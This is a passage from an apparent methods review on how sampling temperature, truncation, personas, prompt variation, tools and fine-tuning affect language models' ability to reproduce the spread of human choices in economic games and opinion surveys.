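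In Foster's matching pennies data, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 moved Qwen3.8's immediate answers further from people's choices in the Row role and slightly closer in the Column role. At k = 8, 96 percent of people in the Row role chose Top. Qwen3.8's share of Top fell from 76.7 to 65.1 percent, so its distance from people grew from 0.19 to 0.31. In the Column role, 16 percent of people chose Left. Qwen3.8's share of Left fell from 57.2 to 54.2 percent, which reduced the distance from 0.41 to 0.38. Both of the model's shares moved towards one half, but this brought them closer to people's share only in the Column role.

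We can also calculate how quickly the variety grows. The entropy H of a one-token answer changes with temperature at the rate

dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the entropy cannot fall as the temperature rises. For the 98:2 split at T = 1, the rate is 0.30 nats per unit of temperature. For two answers with a gap of 14, it is 0.00016. Near the default setting, temperature therefore does least for the most concentrated answers.

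### Fixed scores plus random noise

Buchanan and Foster describe temperature in terms that economists use for human choices. Suppose the sampler adds a random number to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

Uᵢ = zᵢ + Tεᵢ

Each εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, which we can generate as −ln(−ln u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. This procedure chooses every token with exactly its softmax probability. With two tokens, the reason is short. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, so the first token wins with probability

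1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

which is the softmax formula for two options. Temperature is therefore the size of the noise. At T = 1, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a gap of 14 is nearly eight standard deviations.

Economists call this a random utility model. When they apply it to people, they have to infer the scores from choices, and the noise stands for everything they have not measured. A language model's scores are its logits, which researchers can read directly in an open-weight model, and the noise comes only from the sampler.

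Temperature is a poor substitute for differences between people. In the 11–20 game, students who asked for 17 had mostly reasoned one step further than those who asked for 18, so they valued the numbers differently. A higher temperature adds more noise to a single set of scores, which raises the chance of an unpopular request such as 11 as readily as that of 17. The mismatch with human answers comes from the scores rather than the noise, since a model whose logits were the logarithms of the human shares would match the human distribution exactly at T = 1.

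The same temperature also produces different amounts of randomness in different models, because only the ratio of the logits to the temperature matters. In the investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, Gemma 4's logits were almost 40 times as sensitive to value as Llama 3.1 8B's, so Gemma 4 would need a temperature of nearly 40 for its choices to be as random as Llama's at temperature 1.

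Temperature could exactly undo post-training in one special case. If the only effect of post-training were a bias towards familiar text that raised the base model's probabilities to the 11th power, a temperature of 11 would restore them. If training also rewarded some answers more than others, a higher temperature would shrink the effect of the rewards and the base model's own preferences by the same factor, so it would generally not restore the original distribution.

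### Foster's sweep

Foster planned to test seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on the three open-weight models, with immediate answers and no truncation. Above 1.5, none of the models gave enough valid answers to continue. The table shows results at the lowest temperature, the default of 1 and the highest temperature kept. "Less common action" is the average share of replies that chose the action a prompt version produced less often. A version counts as one-sided if at least 95 percent of its replies chose the same action.

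| Model | Temperature | Less common action (%) | One-sided versions, of 216 | Top as Row, k = 8 (%) | Left as Column, k = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.25 | 9.3 | 122 | 76.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1 | 28.9 | 7 | 65.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 31.4 | 2 | 65.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 201 | 97.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 176 | 97.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 152 | 96.5 | 31.7 |
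| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 75 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1 | 36.1 | 0 | 55.4 | 53.7 |

Every model became less predictable, but Gemma 4 changed far less than the others. Its logit gaps must be larger, and we can roughly estimate their size from the number of one-sided versions. A 95:5 split means a gap of T × ln 19, or 2.94T. At T = 1.5, 152 of Gemma 4's 216 versions were still one-sided, so about 70 percent of them had gaps of roughly 4.4 or more. Only seven of Qwen3.8's versions were one-sided at T = 1, so most of its gaps were below 2.9.

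Higher temperatures did not remove Gemma 4's order effect. It chose the first-listed action in 79.0 percent of replies at the lowest temperature and 77.7 percent at the highest. When it played Column at k = 8, higher temperatures moved its share of Left away from both the equilibrium of 12.5 percent and the human share of 16 percent.

In the task with stated probabilities, Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 percentage points at T = 0.25 to 9.1 at T = 1, then rose slightly to 9.5 at T = 1.25. With unequal probabilities, it chose the less likely letter in 1.6, 14.7 and 19.8 percent of replies at these three temperatures, compared with a correct average of 17.3 percent. But an average close to the target can hide large errors. At T = 1, Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter in about 18 percent of replies when the correct rate was 1 percent, and in about 12 percent when the correct rate was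 10 percent.

Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 immediate answers across six temperatures. If the logit gap between its two letters were the same in every version of the task, the gap would have to be at least about 10.7 to produce no such answers in the 3,840 replies at T = 1.5. Nemotron chose the less likely letter about 37 percent of the time at every temperature because it preferred the named letter. A higher temperature could weaken that preference but not reverse it.

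### Why other experiments found different effects

In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues got about the same results at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which is consistent with a model that has very large gaps in score between its top answer and the others. But a test at 0.5 is weaker evidence about the default temperature of 1 than it seems, because the lower temperature makes less likely answers rarer. If 1,000 replies at 0.5 are identical, the other numbers could still have a combined probability of up to 0.3 percent. At a temperature of 1, that 0.3 percent would become about 5 percent if it all fell on one number, or about 14 percent if nine numbers shared it equally.

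In this game, GPT-4o answered 19 almost every time at temperature 0.5 in Gao and colleagues' test, and in 87 percent of Manning and Horton's games at temperature 1. If a one-token answer has a probability of 87 percent at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises it to at least 97.8 percent. Most of the difference between the two studies could therefore come from temperature, although their prompts also differed.

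Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o at several temperatures on opinion questions with five possible answers. They called the model 100 times per question, each time with a different personal description, and compared the pooled answers with a Pew Research Center survey.

| Temperature | Average total variation distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.490 |
| 1.0 | 0.479 |
| 1.3 | 0.471 |
| 1.5 | 0.463 |

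The distance fell steadily, but only by 0.027 over the whole range. In a test on a larger set of 20 questions, with each combination of description and question repeated 50 times, 57 of the 100 combinations gave the same answer every time at T = 1. The average entropy was 0.145 nats, out of a possible 1.61, and raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.069 nats.

Temperature had a larger effect in operations management. Zhang and colleagues varied it for Qwen 2.5 32B in the experiment where a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. As it rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the model's orders for the high-margin product spread over a wider range and came closer to people's. Temperature could change the results more here than in the 11–20 game because a seller can choose among many neighbouring quantities, some of which probably have similar scores, and because the highest setting was 1.5 instead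 of 1. The model also made decisions over several rounds and saw its earlier results, so a random difference in one order could change the prompts that followed. A one-shot choice between two actions has no range of neighbouring quantities and no earlier rounds.

They then searched for the best combination of temperature and truncation in all nine experiments. Tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance by 12 to 76 percent for this model and by 4 to 51 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The best temperature varied between experiments, and some good results required values of 3 or more. But they tuned the settings against the same human data they used to measure the improvement, so the results show how well a setting can fit known answers. A researcher studying a new game has no human answers to tune against, and the differences between experiments suggest that settings tuned on one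 game may not work for another.

A persona panel produced the opposite pattern. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a short description of a person and had it play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Thirteen combinations of persona and game condition had first-round choices at all three temperatures.

| Temperature | Choices | Average entropy within a combination (bits) | Entropy of all choices pooled (bits) |
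|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 544 | 0.448 | 0.831 |
| 1.0 | 284 | 0.257 | 0.782 |
| 1.3 | 284 | 0.288 | 0.770 |

An even split between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit. The pooled figures are much higher than the others because some combinations nearly always produced one action and some nearly always produced the other.

For a one-token answer with the same prompt and the same model, entropy cannot fall when the temperature rises, so something else must explain the drop from 0.448 to 0.257. Small samples understate entropy, and the samples at the two higher temperatures were about half the size, but this bias is only about 0.02 bits, much less than the drop. Chance or a change in the service between runs could account for some of the rest. Nakajima draws no conclusion about the cause, and the result is better evidence that such comparisons can be noisy than that temperature has an unusual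 effect.

### Invalid answers

The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so a high temperature also gives more probability to tokens that make no sense as answers. Buchanan and Foster note that it moves the total probability of the valid options towards their share of the vocabulary, which is 0.002 percent for two options among 100,000 tokens.

Output can deteriorate suddenly as temperature rises. Suppose one action dominates and 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 20 below it. The combined probability of those tokens is 0.02 percent at T = 1, 1.1 percent at 1.25, 14 percent at 1.5 and 82 percent at 2. At T = 17, two actions whose logits differ by 14 would be split roughly 70:30, but only about one reply in 21,000 would contain either action.

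Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95 percent of the replies in a first batch were valid, and tested no higher temperatures after one failed.

| Model | Highest temperature kept | Valid replies (%) | First temperature dropped | Valid replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 1 | 98.2 | 1.25 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 1.25 | 97.0 | 1.5 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 2 | 87.0 |

Some invalid replies had the wrong format or named a letter that was not on offer. Others ran to the 256-token limit, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. At T = 2, this happened in 199 of Gemma 4's 3,024 replies.

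Zhang and colleagues gave the model up to three attempts at each answer and excluded any simulation in which all three failed. The proportion of complete simulations often dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.5. Discarding invalid replies does little harm when answers are one token long, because the odds between two actions do not depend on the other tokens. In longer replies, a line of reasoning that takes more words has more chances to become invalid, so discarding the failures makes its conclusion look less common than it was.

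A reply can also be in a valid format but contain a strange value. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was more prone to giving extreme numbers at high temperatures when they did not ask it to explain its reasoning first. These numbers put its answers very far from people's on the Wasserstein measure, which accounts for the size of an error.

### Answers longer than one token

The proof that temperature doesn't change which token is most probable applies only to a single token. Software applies the temperature to each token separately, so when answers span several tokens, changing the temperature can change which complete answer is most common.

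Suppose a model writes its request in the 11–20 game one digit at a time. At T = 1, the first digit is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, the model writes 7 or 8 with equal probability, and after a 2 it always writes 0. The most common request is therefore 20, at 40 percent, while 17 and 18 are at 30 percent each. At T = 0.5, the first digit is 1 with probability 0.36/0.52, or 69.2 percent. This puts 17 and 18 at 34.6 percent each and 20 at 30.8 percent.

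Pooling several versions of a prompt can have a similar effect. If one version produces Top 99 percent of the time at T = 1 and two others each produce it 30 percent of the time, the pooled share of Top is 53 percent. At T = 0.5 the pooled share falls to 44 percent, so Top becomes the less common action, although the most likely action in each version stays the same.

When a model reasons first, temperature affects every token of its argument, so a higher temperature may only produce more ways of justifying the same choice. A long argument is also more likely to contain an error. If one token in 1,000 is nonsense, a 1,000-token argument has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such token, compared with 0.1 percent for a one-token answer. Foster varied the temperature only for immediate answers, so those results do not show whether a higher temperature would make the reasoning models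 less predictable.

### Cut-offs and hidden settings

Each of the three usual rules for discarding unlikely tokens would remove C from the three-action example with shares of 80, 15 and 5 percent:

- **Top-k** keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, it keeps A and B.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it also keeps A and B, which together have 95 percent.
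- **Min-p** keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leader's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 8 percent.

After rescaling, A has 84.2 percent and B has 15.8 percent. These rules can only remove answers, so on their own they make a distribution more concentrated. With a top-p of 0.95, a model that splits 98:2 between two answers always gives the more likely one. When Jang and colleagues tried top-p values from 0.5 to 1 on the opinion questions, the distance from the survey stayed between 0.482 and 0.493.

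Cut-offs are more useful with a high temperature because they remove many of the nonsense tokens. The order in which the sampler applies the two then matters. If it first applies a temperature of 2 to the 98:2 split, the shares become 87.5 and 12.5 percent, and a top-p of 0.95 keeps both answers. If it applies the cut-off first, only one answer remains, and changing the temperature afterwards cannot restore the other.

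Researchers may not control these settings in commercial models. Foster could set the temperature to 1 for GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash but had to run Claude Haiku 5.5 at the provider's default. Nakajima set the temperature for GPT-4.1 to 0.7 in most runs and intended a top-p of 1, but the software left the top-p value out of the request, so the provider's default applied. The penalties on repeated tokens were also at the provider's defaults.

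### What a study should report

Besides the baseline settings, a study should report which values the researchers chose and which they left to the provider. It should also give the dates of the calls, the number of invalid replies at each temperature, and the rule for repeating or discarding those replies.

Researchers should use temperature 1 without truncation as the main condition if the interface allows it, because this leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. For immediate one-token answers, they should also publish the token probabilities if they can read them, so that anyone can calculate the distribution at other temperatures without querying the model again. If they can only sample answers, testing a second temperature would show whether a constant answer comes from a large gap between the answers' probabilities or from a low temperature setting.

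If researchers choose a temperature because it brings the model's answers closer to people's, they should tune it on one set of games and report how far the model's answers are from people's on another.

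## Recovering a population's spread from one model

One objection to comparing a model with a crowd is that a human distribution usually contains one answer from each of many people, while a model's contains many answers from one system. We wouldn't call a person faulty for giving the same answer every time, so it is not clear that a model should vary as much as a hundred people do.

### Variation within a person and between people

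Suppose each of the 108 students in Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game would request the same number every time. Each student's modal share would then be 100 percent, although the group's is only 32 percent. A constant answer shared by a fraction h of the group is 1 − h away from the group's distribution, so the average total variation distance over all the students is

1 − Σ h² = 0.78

GPT-4 always requested 19, which puts it 0.88 away from the group, the same distance as every student who chose 19. By this measure, the average student would be almost as far from the group as GPT-4 is.

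Suppose instead that every student picks a number at random each time, using the group's shares as probabilities. Asking each student once would produce about the same table of results. We would have to ask them twice to see the difference, because students with a fixed number would always repeat it, while students picking at random would repeat theirs 22 percent of the time.

Real people seem to be somewhere in between. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses the answers that about 2,000 people gave to 49 survey questions on two occasions. Once the average answer to each question is removed, about 61 percent of the remaining variance comes from differences between people that lasted from one occasion to the next. Some of the other 39 percent may be real indecision, and some may be careless answering. People may also be more or less consistent in games than in surveys.

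People also sometimes randomise on purpose. Foster cites an experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva asked people to choose between two lotteries and offered to toss a simulated coin for them for a small charge. 29 percent paid for a toss at least once. But in laboratory games with mixed equilibria, a group's choices often come close to the equilibrium shares even though individual members depart from them.

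A model that always gives the same answer is probably more rigid than most people, but comparing it with a crowd exaggerates the difference. Whether the exaggeration matters depends on what the model represents. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two interpretations, in which the model represents either one person, whose repeated answers show within-person variation, or a whole population, from which each answer is a random draw.

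Studies that substitute models for human participants usually need the replies to vary as a population's would. In the standard method, which Jang and colleagues call silicon sampling, researchers write a set of personas, call the model once for each, and count each reply as one respondent. They treat the pooled replies as an estimate of what a population would say. If the replies lack the population's spread, the estimate is wrong, even if a single person would answer just as consistently.

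Calling a model repeatedly with the same persona does not reproduce the variation among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini's answers to a repeated persona had a variance of 0.098, only about 12 percent of the 0.808 variance in human answers that the persona could not predict. Averaging more calls estimates the model's usual answer to that persona more precisely, but it does not add the answers of people who would have responded differently.

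Researchers have tried several ways to recover the spread. Each changes a different part of the process, so the results also help show where the spread is lost.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Models may no longer have the information needed to reproduce a distribution. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o prompts that stated one of five distributions. They tried eight types of prompt, each asking for one draw per call. Some also told the model how uneven its earlier answers had been, named mode collapse as the problem, gave 20 shuffled examples, or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The average total variation error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all eight.

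With two other prompts, the model described the distribution in a single call. It either listed 20 sample answers or wrote the probabilities, and in the second case an ordinary program sampled from them. Both methods had an average error of 0.03.

That test is easy because a model can describe a stated distribution by copying the numbers. Opinion questions are harder because the model has to supply the proportions itself. When Jang and colleagues pooled GPT-4o's replies to 100 Pew survey questions across 100 personas, the average distance from people's answers was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o once per question, without personas, for the population's whole distribution, the distance fell to 0.22.

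The advantage held even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, where its descriptions had an average error of 0.34 and the pooled persona answers had an error of 0.49. Llama 3.1 8B could describe distributions even before post-training. Its base version could write lists with errors below 0.20 for all five stated distributions, and its tuned version got within 0.10. So post-training made this model worse at drawing single answers but not at describing the distribution they should come from.

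Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters' preference for familiar text causes mode collapse, recommend a very similar method called verbalized sampling, in which the user prompts the model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and more capable models tended to benefit more. On the 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues measured an error of 0.23 with this method and 0.22 with their own.

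For a one-shot game, a researcher could ask the model for the distribution of choices and then draw as many simulated players from it as needed. But the opinion results do not show how accurate that distribution would be. For an unfamiliar game, the model has to predict how people will reason. Jang and colleagues also warn that nobody can check the distribution in advance without human data for the population.

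A description of a population's choices also doesn't show which individuals would make them. Suppose a model correctly reports that half of a population would cooperate in one game and half would cooperate in another. The same people might cooperate in both games, or one half might cooperate only in the first and the other half only in the second. A simulation that follows individuals through several decisions has to distinguish these cases, so it needs a separate answer from each simulated person.

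### Giving the model different people to play

Personas could restore a population's spread even if each one always gave the same answer, as long as different personas gave different answers. In Jang and colleagues' repeated calls to GPT-4o, 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question always produced the same answer, and another 23 produced one answer more than 90 percent of the time.

The differences between personas did not reproduce the differences between people. The personas listed race, sex, age, education, income and political party. To check whether they described the wrong people, Jang and colleagues drew new personas from the respondents to each question. The error was 0.48, slightly higher than before, though the difference was not statistically significant.

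Demographic details did no better in the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues recorded the age, gender, race, income, education, religion, employment and marital status of 143 people who played it, then gave these details to the models. The models' answers became neither more varied nor more human-like. This is not surprising, because age and marital status are poor predictors of how many steps ahead a person will think.

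In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, personas based on 50 human participants brought the models somewhat closer to people in coordination games. But the models still did significantly worse than people when the game rewarded players for choosing differently from each other.

Personality traits can have a much larger effect. With the original wording of Nakajima's repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4.1 never cooperated in the first round when it had no persona. Nakajima then generated 16 personas, one for each combination of two age bands and three traits (agreeable or competitive, patient or impulsive, and risk-averse or risk-seeking). Average cooperation across the personas was between 35 and 51 percent in four versions of the game, and in three of them it was within the 36 to 63 percent reference range Nakajima had set beforehand.

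Differences between personas, rather than between repeated calls to the same persona, accounted for an estimated 47 to 96 percent of this variety, depending on the statistical assumptions. In this respect, the panel resembles a group of people who each answer fairly consistently.

However, the average depends on which personas the researcher includes. Eight of the sixteen personas had at least two of the three traits that Nakajima classed as cooperative. In one version, these eight cooperated 86.5 percent of the time and the other eight 14.6 percent, for an average of about 51 percent. With twelve cooperative personas and four others, the average would have been about 69 percent. A match with human data is weak evidence about the model when the researcher could have changed the result by changing the mix of traits.

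Using several models instead of one does not solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a task in which participants list words that start with a given letter, and took each simulated participant's answer from a randomly chosen model. The models used much the same words, so the answers still varied less than people's. We would expect this from Parikh's census of favourite words, in which different models often had the same favourite.

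### Varying the order and the wording

If a small change in a prompt can replace one constant answer with another, many small changes might produce a spread of answers. Jang and colleagues based a method on this sensitivity. They kept the persona the same but randomly chose one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona, which gives 36 combinations. They still made 100 calls per question.

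This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the survey by 21 percent, from 0.46 to 0.36. The comparison was repeated on three open-weight models.

| Model | Fixed prompt, personas | Varied prompts, personas | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Changing only spaces, punctuation and a prefix had almost no effect on the variety of GPT-4o's answers. The full method raised the average entropy of repeated answers to the same persona and question by 0.417 nats, about six times as much as raising the temperature to 1.5 did.

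When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost any added variety will bring its answers closer to those of a varied population, so a smaller error doesn't prove that the new answers are realistic. Jang and colleagues therefore compared Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas. With varied prompts, the correlation between the model's party differences and those in the survey rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the differences had the right sign on 76 percent of questions, up from 64 percent. Random noise would have blurred the party differences, so some of the added variety must reflect information about the personas.

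The same method is riskier in a game with two actions, because pooling both orders gives an even split whenever a model chooses by list position. In Foster's matching pennies game, an even split is close to how people played in the Row role at k = 2, where 48 percent chose Top. But at k = 8, Nemotron tends to choose the first-listed action as Column, which gives a pooled share of 47 percent Left, while 16 percent of people chose Left.

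The result can also depend heavily on which rewordings a researcher tries. Nakajima reworded and moved one sentence in GPT-4.1's prompt, which gave the chance of another round, without changing its meaning. First-round cooperation without a persona rose from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. Including more prompts like the second version would simulate a more cooperative population, and the game gives researchers no basis for choosing how many to include.

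### A tool that draws random numbers

Foster gave six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could use it up to four times per decision, and they chose the final action themselves. This setup distinguishes a failure to choose the right mixed strategy from a failure to carry it out.

The table shows the average error in percentage points, first for the task with stated probabilities and then for matching pennies, where the error is the distance from equilibrium.

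| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, tool | Matching pennies, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their errors were about as small as a perfect randomiser's. A perfect randomiser would have had an average error of about 2.5 points for the three commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones, which gave more replies. The models could evidently turn a random number into the right choice, but they lacked a good random number without the tool.

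Several models did not draw a random number when it would have helped. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, where the payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either action, but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8. Gemini used it every time at k = 2 and in 38 percent of decisions at k = 8. When Row's prize for Top was large, these models usually had a reason to choose one action, so they did not randomise. Using the tool was not always enough to produce the right distribution. Nemotron drew a number in 94 percent of decisions at the higher values of k and still had the wrong distribution as Column.

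An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still gain about 4 to 14 percent over the equilibrium payoff against Nemotron, Qwen3.8, Gemini and Gemma 4. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Randomising better can make a model behave less like people. With the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose Top about half the time at every value of k, as the equilibrium requires, which made its play harder to exploit. Without the tool, it had chosen Top at k = 8 almost as often as people did, so the tool made its play much less human in that role.

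### A mixture of reasoning levels

Manning and Horton thought people's answers in the 11–20 game vary because people think different numbers of steps ahead, and they tried to reproduce those differences with GPT-4o. They wrote ten prompts, most of which described a player by level of reasoning, such as one who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3, and explained what the levels mean. They ran the model 100 times with each prompt, letting it reason before answering, to get a distribution of answers for each kind of player.

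They then looked for the mixture of prompts that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's students. If P is the human distribution and P_θ is the distribution from prompt θ, the task is to choose weights w_θ that minimise

d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ)

where no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and d measures the difference between two distributions. Suppose one prompt always produces 19 and another produces 17 and 18 equally often. If 20 percent of a crowd choose 19, 40 percent choose 18 and 40 percent choose 17, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 match it exactly, although neither prompt does so alone.

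Five of the ten prompts received some weight.

| Player described in the prompt | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9 |
| Varies between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9 |
| Picks among lower numbers at random | 11.4 |
| Level 0 | 6.5 |
| Varies between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3 |

This resembles the mixture of player types that Arad and Rubinstein inferred from the students' choices. With the mixture, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

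Manning and Horton kept the same weights for the two variants of the game, because a good fit to the data used for fitting proves little. The mixture's divergence was 0.15 in the costless version and 0.28 in the cycle version, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o without special prompts. People play these variants differently from the basic game, so the mixture had to change its answers to fit them this well.

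#### Prompts that fit only one game

To show why the second test matters, Manning and Horton put three sets of arbitrary prompts through the same fitting procedure. One set had ten players, each of whom always picks a different number from 11 to 20. Weighting each player by the share of students who picked that number reproduces the basic game perfectly. But the players ignore the rules, so their combined distribution of choices is the same in every variant. Calculated from the students' data, its total variation distance from human choices is 0 in the basic game and about 0.44 in both variants. On Manning and Horton's measure, it did worse in the variants than GPT-4o with no special prompt.

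The other sets fit even the basic game poorly. Among 20 historical figures, the procedure gave 89 percent of the weight to Julius Caesar and most of the rest to Confucius, for a divergence of 2.16. Among the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, it gave all the weight to one, for a divergence of 2.36. With both sets, the model mostly chose 19 in the variants. Descriptions of how far a player thinks ahead were enough to produce different strategies, but different names and personalities were not.

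#### New games

Manning and Horton next used the mixture to predict people's choices in four games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, before collecting any of those choices. The divergence between its predictions and people's choices was 53 to 73 percent lower than for GPT-4o without special prompts. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new participants' choices better than the original students' choices did. Each set of arbitrary prompts did no better than GPT-4o without special prompts in at least two of the four games.

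Their largest test used a family of 883,320 games. The games differed in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Some rewarded players for matching an opponent and others for undercutting one. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained.

With so few people per game, they could not compare full distributions, so they calculated the geometric average of the probabilities each method gave to the numbers people chose. By this measure, the mixture gave those numbers 1.54 times as much probability as unprompted GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k reasoning in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels.

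They also compared the mixture with a forecast that gives every permitted number the same probability. The mixture's advantage over this forecast was only 1.22, smaller than its advantage over the other methods, so those methods did worse than the equal-probability forecast. Dividing the ratios puts all the methods on one scale.

| Method | Probability given to people's choices, relative to equal probabilities |
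|---|---|
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 1.22 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.89 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o without special prompts | 0.79 |

For these figures, Manning and Horton allowed for random play by giving 20 percent weight to equal probabilities in every method except the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. Even with that help, unprompted GPT-4o did worse than a forecast with no knowledge of the game, so much of the mixture's advantage over GPT-4o could come from spreading the answers out. Spreading alone cannot produce the remaining factor of 1.22, which is better evidence that the mixture also predicts which numbers people favour.

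These simulations all used GPT-4o and games related to the one used for fitting. There is little reason to expect a mixture of reasoning levels to work in a game where people differ mainly in generosity.

### Learning from human choices

Researchers can also show a model how people play. Gao and colleagues put three worked answers to the 11–20 game in the prompt. The models' answers clustered around these examples, whether they were 18, 19 and 20 or 11, 12 and 13. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper, which contains the human results, brought both models' answers closer to the students' answers, but a significant difference remained.

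Fine-tuning worked better. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons that Arad and Rubinstein had published, including those of students who said they had guessed. Afterwards, the model's answers were no longer distinguishable from the students' in a permutation test. We would expect this from supervised fine-tuning on varied examples. It also shows that a single model can produce a population's spread of answers from one prompt, so the design of these models does not make a constant answer unavoidable.

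But Gao and colleagues tested the model on the same data it had learned from. Like the ten players who always pick a given number, it could have matched the students without learning anything that applies to another game.

Centaur is a more demanding test of whether such training generalises. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on a large collection of human choices from many experiments to imitate human behaviour. This training gave Centaur a good spread of answers in the 11–20 game, but their distribution did not match that of the students' answers.

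### Matching people and predicting how they respond

Researchers often want to know what people would do if the rules changed. A model can match a population's overall distribution and still get this wrong. Suppose 80 percent of people choose the high number in one game and 20 percent do in another with different rules, so that half the choices across both games are high. A simulation that reversed the two percentages would match that overall share but predict the opposite response to the change in rules.

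Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, encountered this problem with Manning and Horton's games. They used a language model to turn human choices in 596 games into short profiles, which rated features such as sensitivity to payoffs from 0 to 10 and gave evidence for the ratings. A second model used these profiles to simulate players in 884 other games. They scored the simulations on a scale where 0 means matching human choices no better than random choice would, and 100 means matching them about as closely as another sample of people would.

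| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| No profile | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose personas | 37.1 |
| Sensitivity to payoffs only | 73.5 |
| All seven features | 70.8 |

These scores pool all games with the same bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared each simulated request with human choices in the same game, the model did better without a profile. The profiles had improved the overall mix of requests, but the model may not have assigned those requests to the right games. Manning and Horton scored each human choice against the prediction for its own game, so their result is better evidence that a simulation can adapt to new rules.

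A profile can also worsen the results in a different kind of game. When Na and colleagues simulated groups contributing to a shared fund, the payoff-sensitivity profiles scored −68, compared with −1 for no profile and 65.5 for profiles based on how people had behaved in earlier games of that kind.

Nakajima shows that matching averages can reveal little about the effect of a change. Suppose any cooperation rate from 0.36 to 0.63 counts as human-like in each of two conditions. A simulation could pass with 0.63 in the first and 0.36 in the second, or the reverse, so the effect of the change could be anything from −0.27 to +0.27. Even exact distributions in both conditions would not show who had changed, because if half the population cooperates each time, either nobody or everybody could have switched.

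In Nakajima's own panel, raising the chance of another round from 10 to 90 percent increased cooperation by about 8 percentage points under either wording. The 95 percent intervals ran from roughly −18 to +33 points, so the response remained unclear even though the panel had mostly passed the test on averages. Nakajima also cites a study by Li and Ji of eleven interventions and 59,508 people, in which prompts that made simulated answers more realistic did not reliably improve predictions of the interventions' effects.

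The evidence that models can predict responses is stronger when they do not have to play every participant. Nakajima describes work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who gave language models descriptions of 70 survey experiments and asked them to forecast 469 effects. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but tended to be too large. As with the opinion questions, the models described what a population would do instead of answering as each member.
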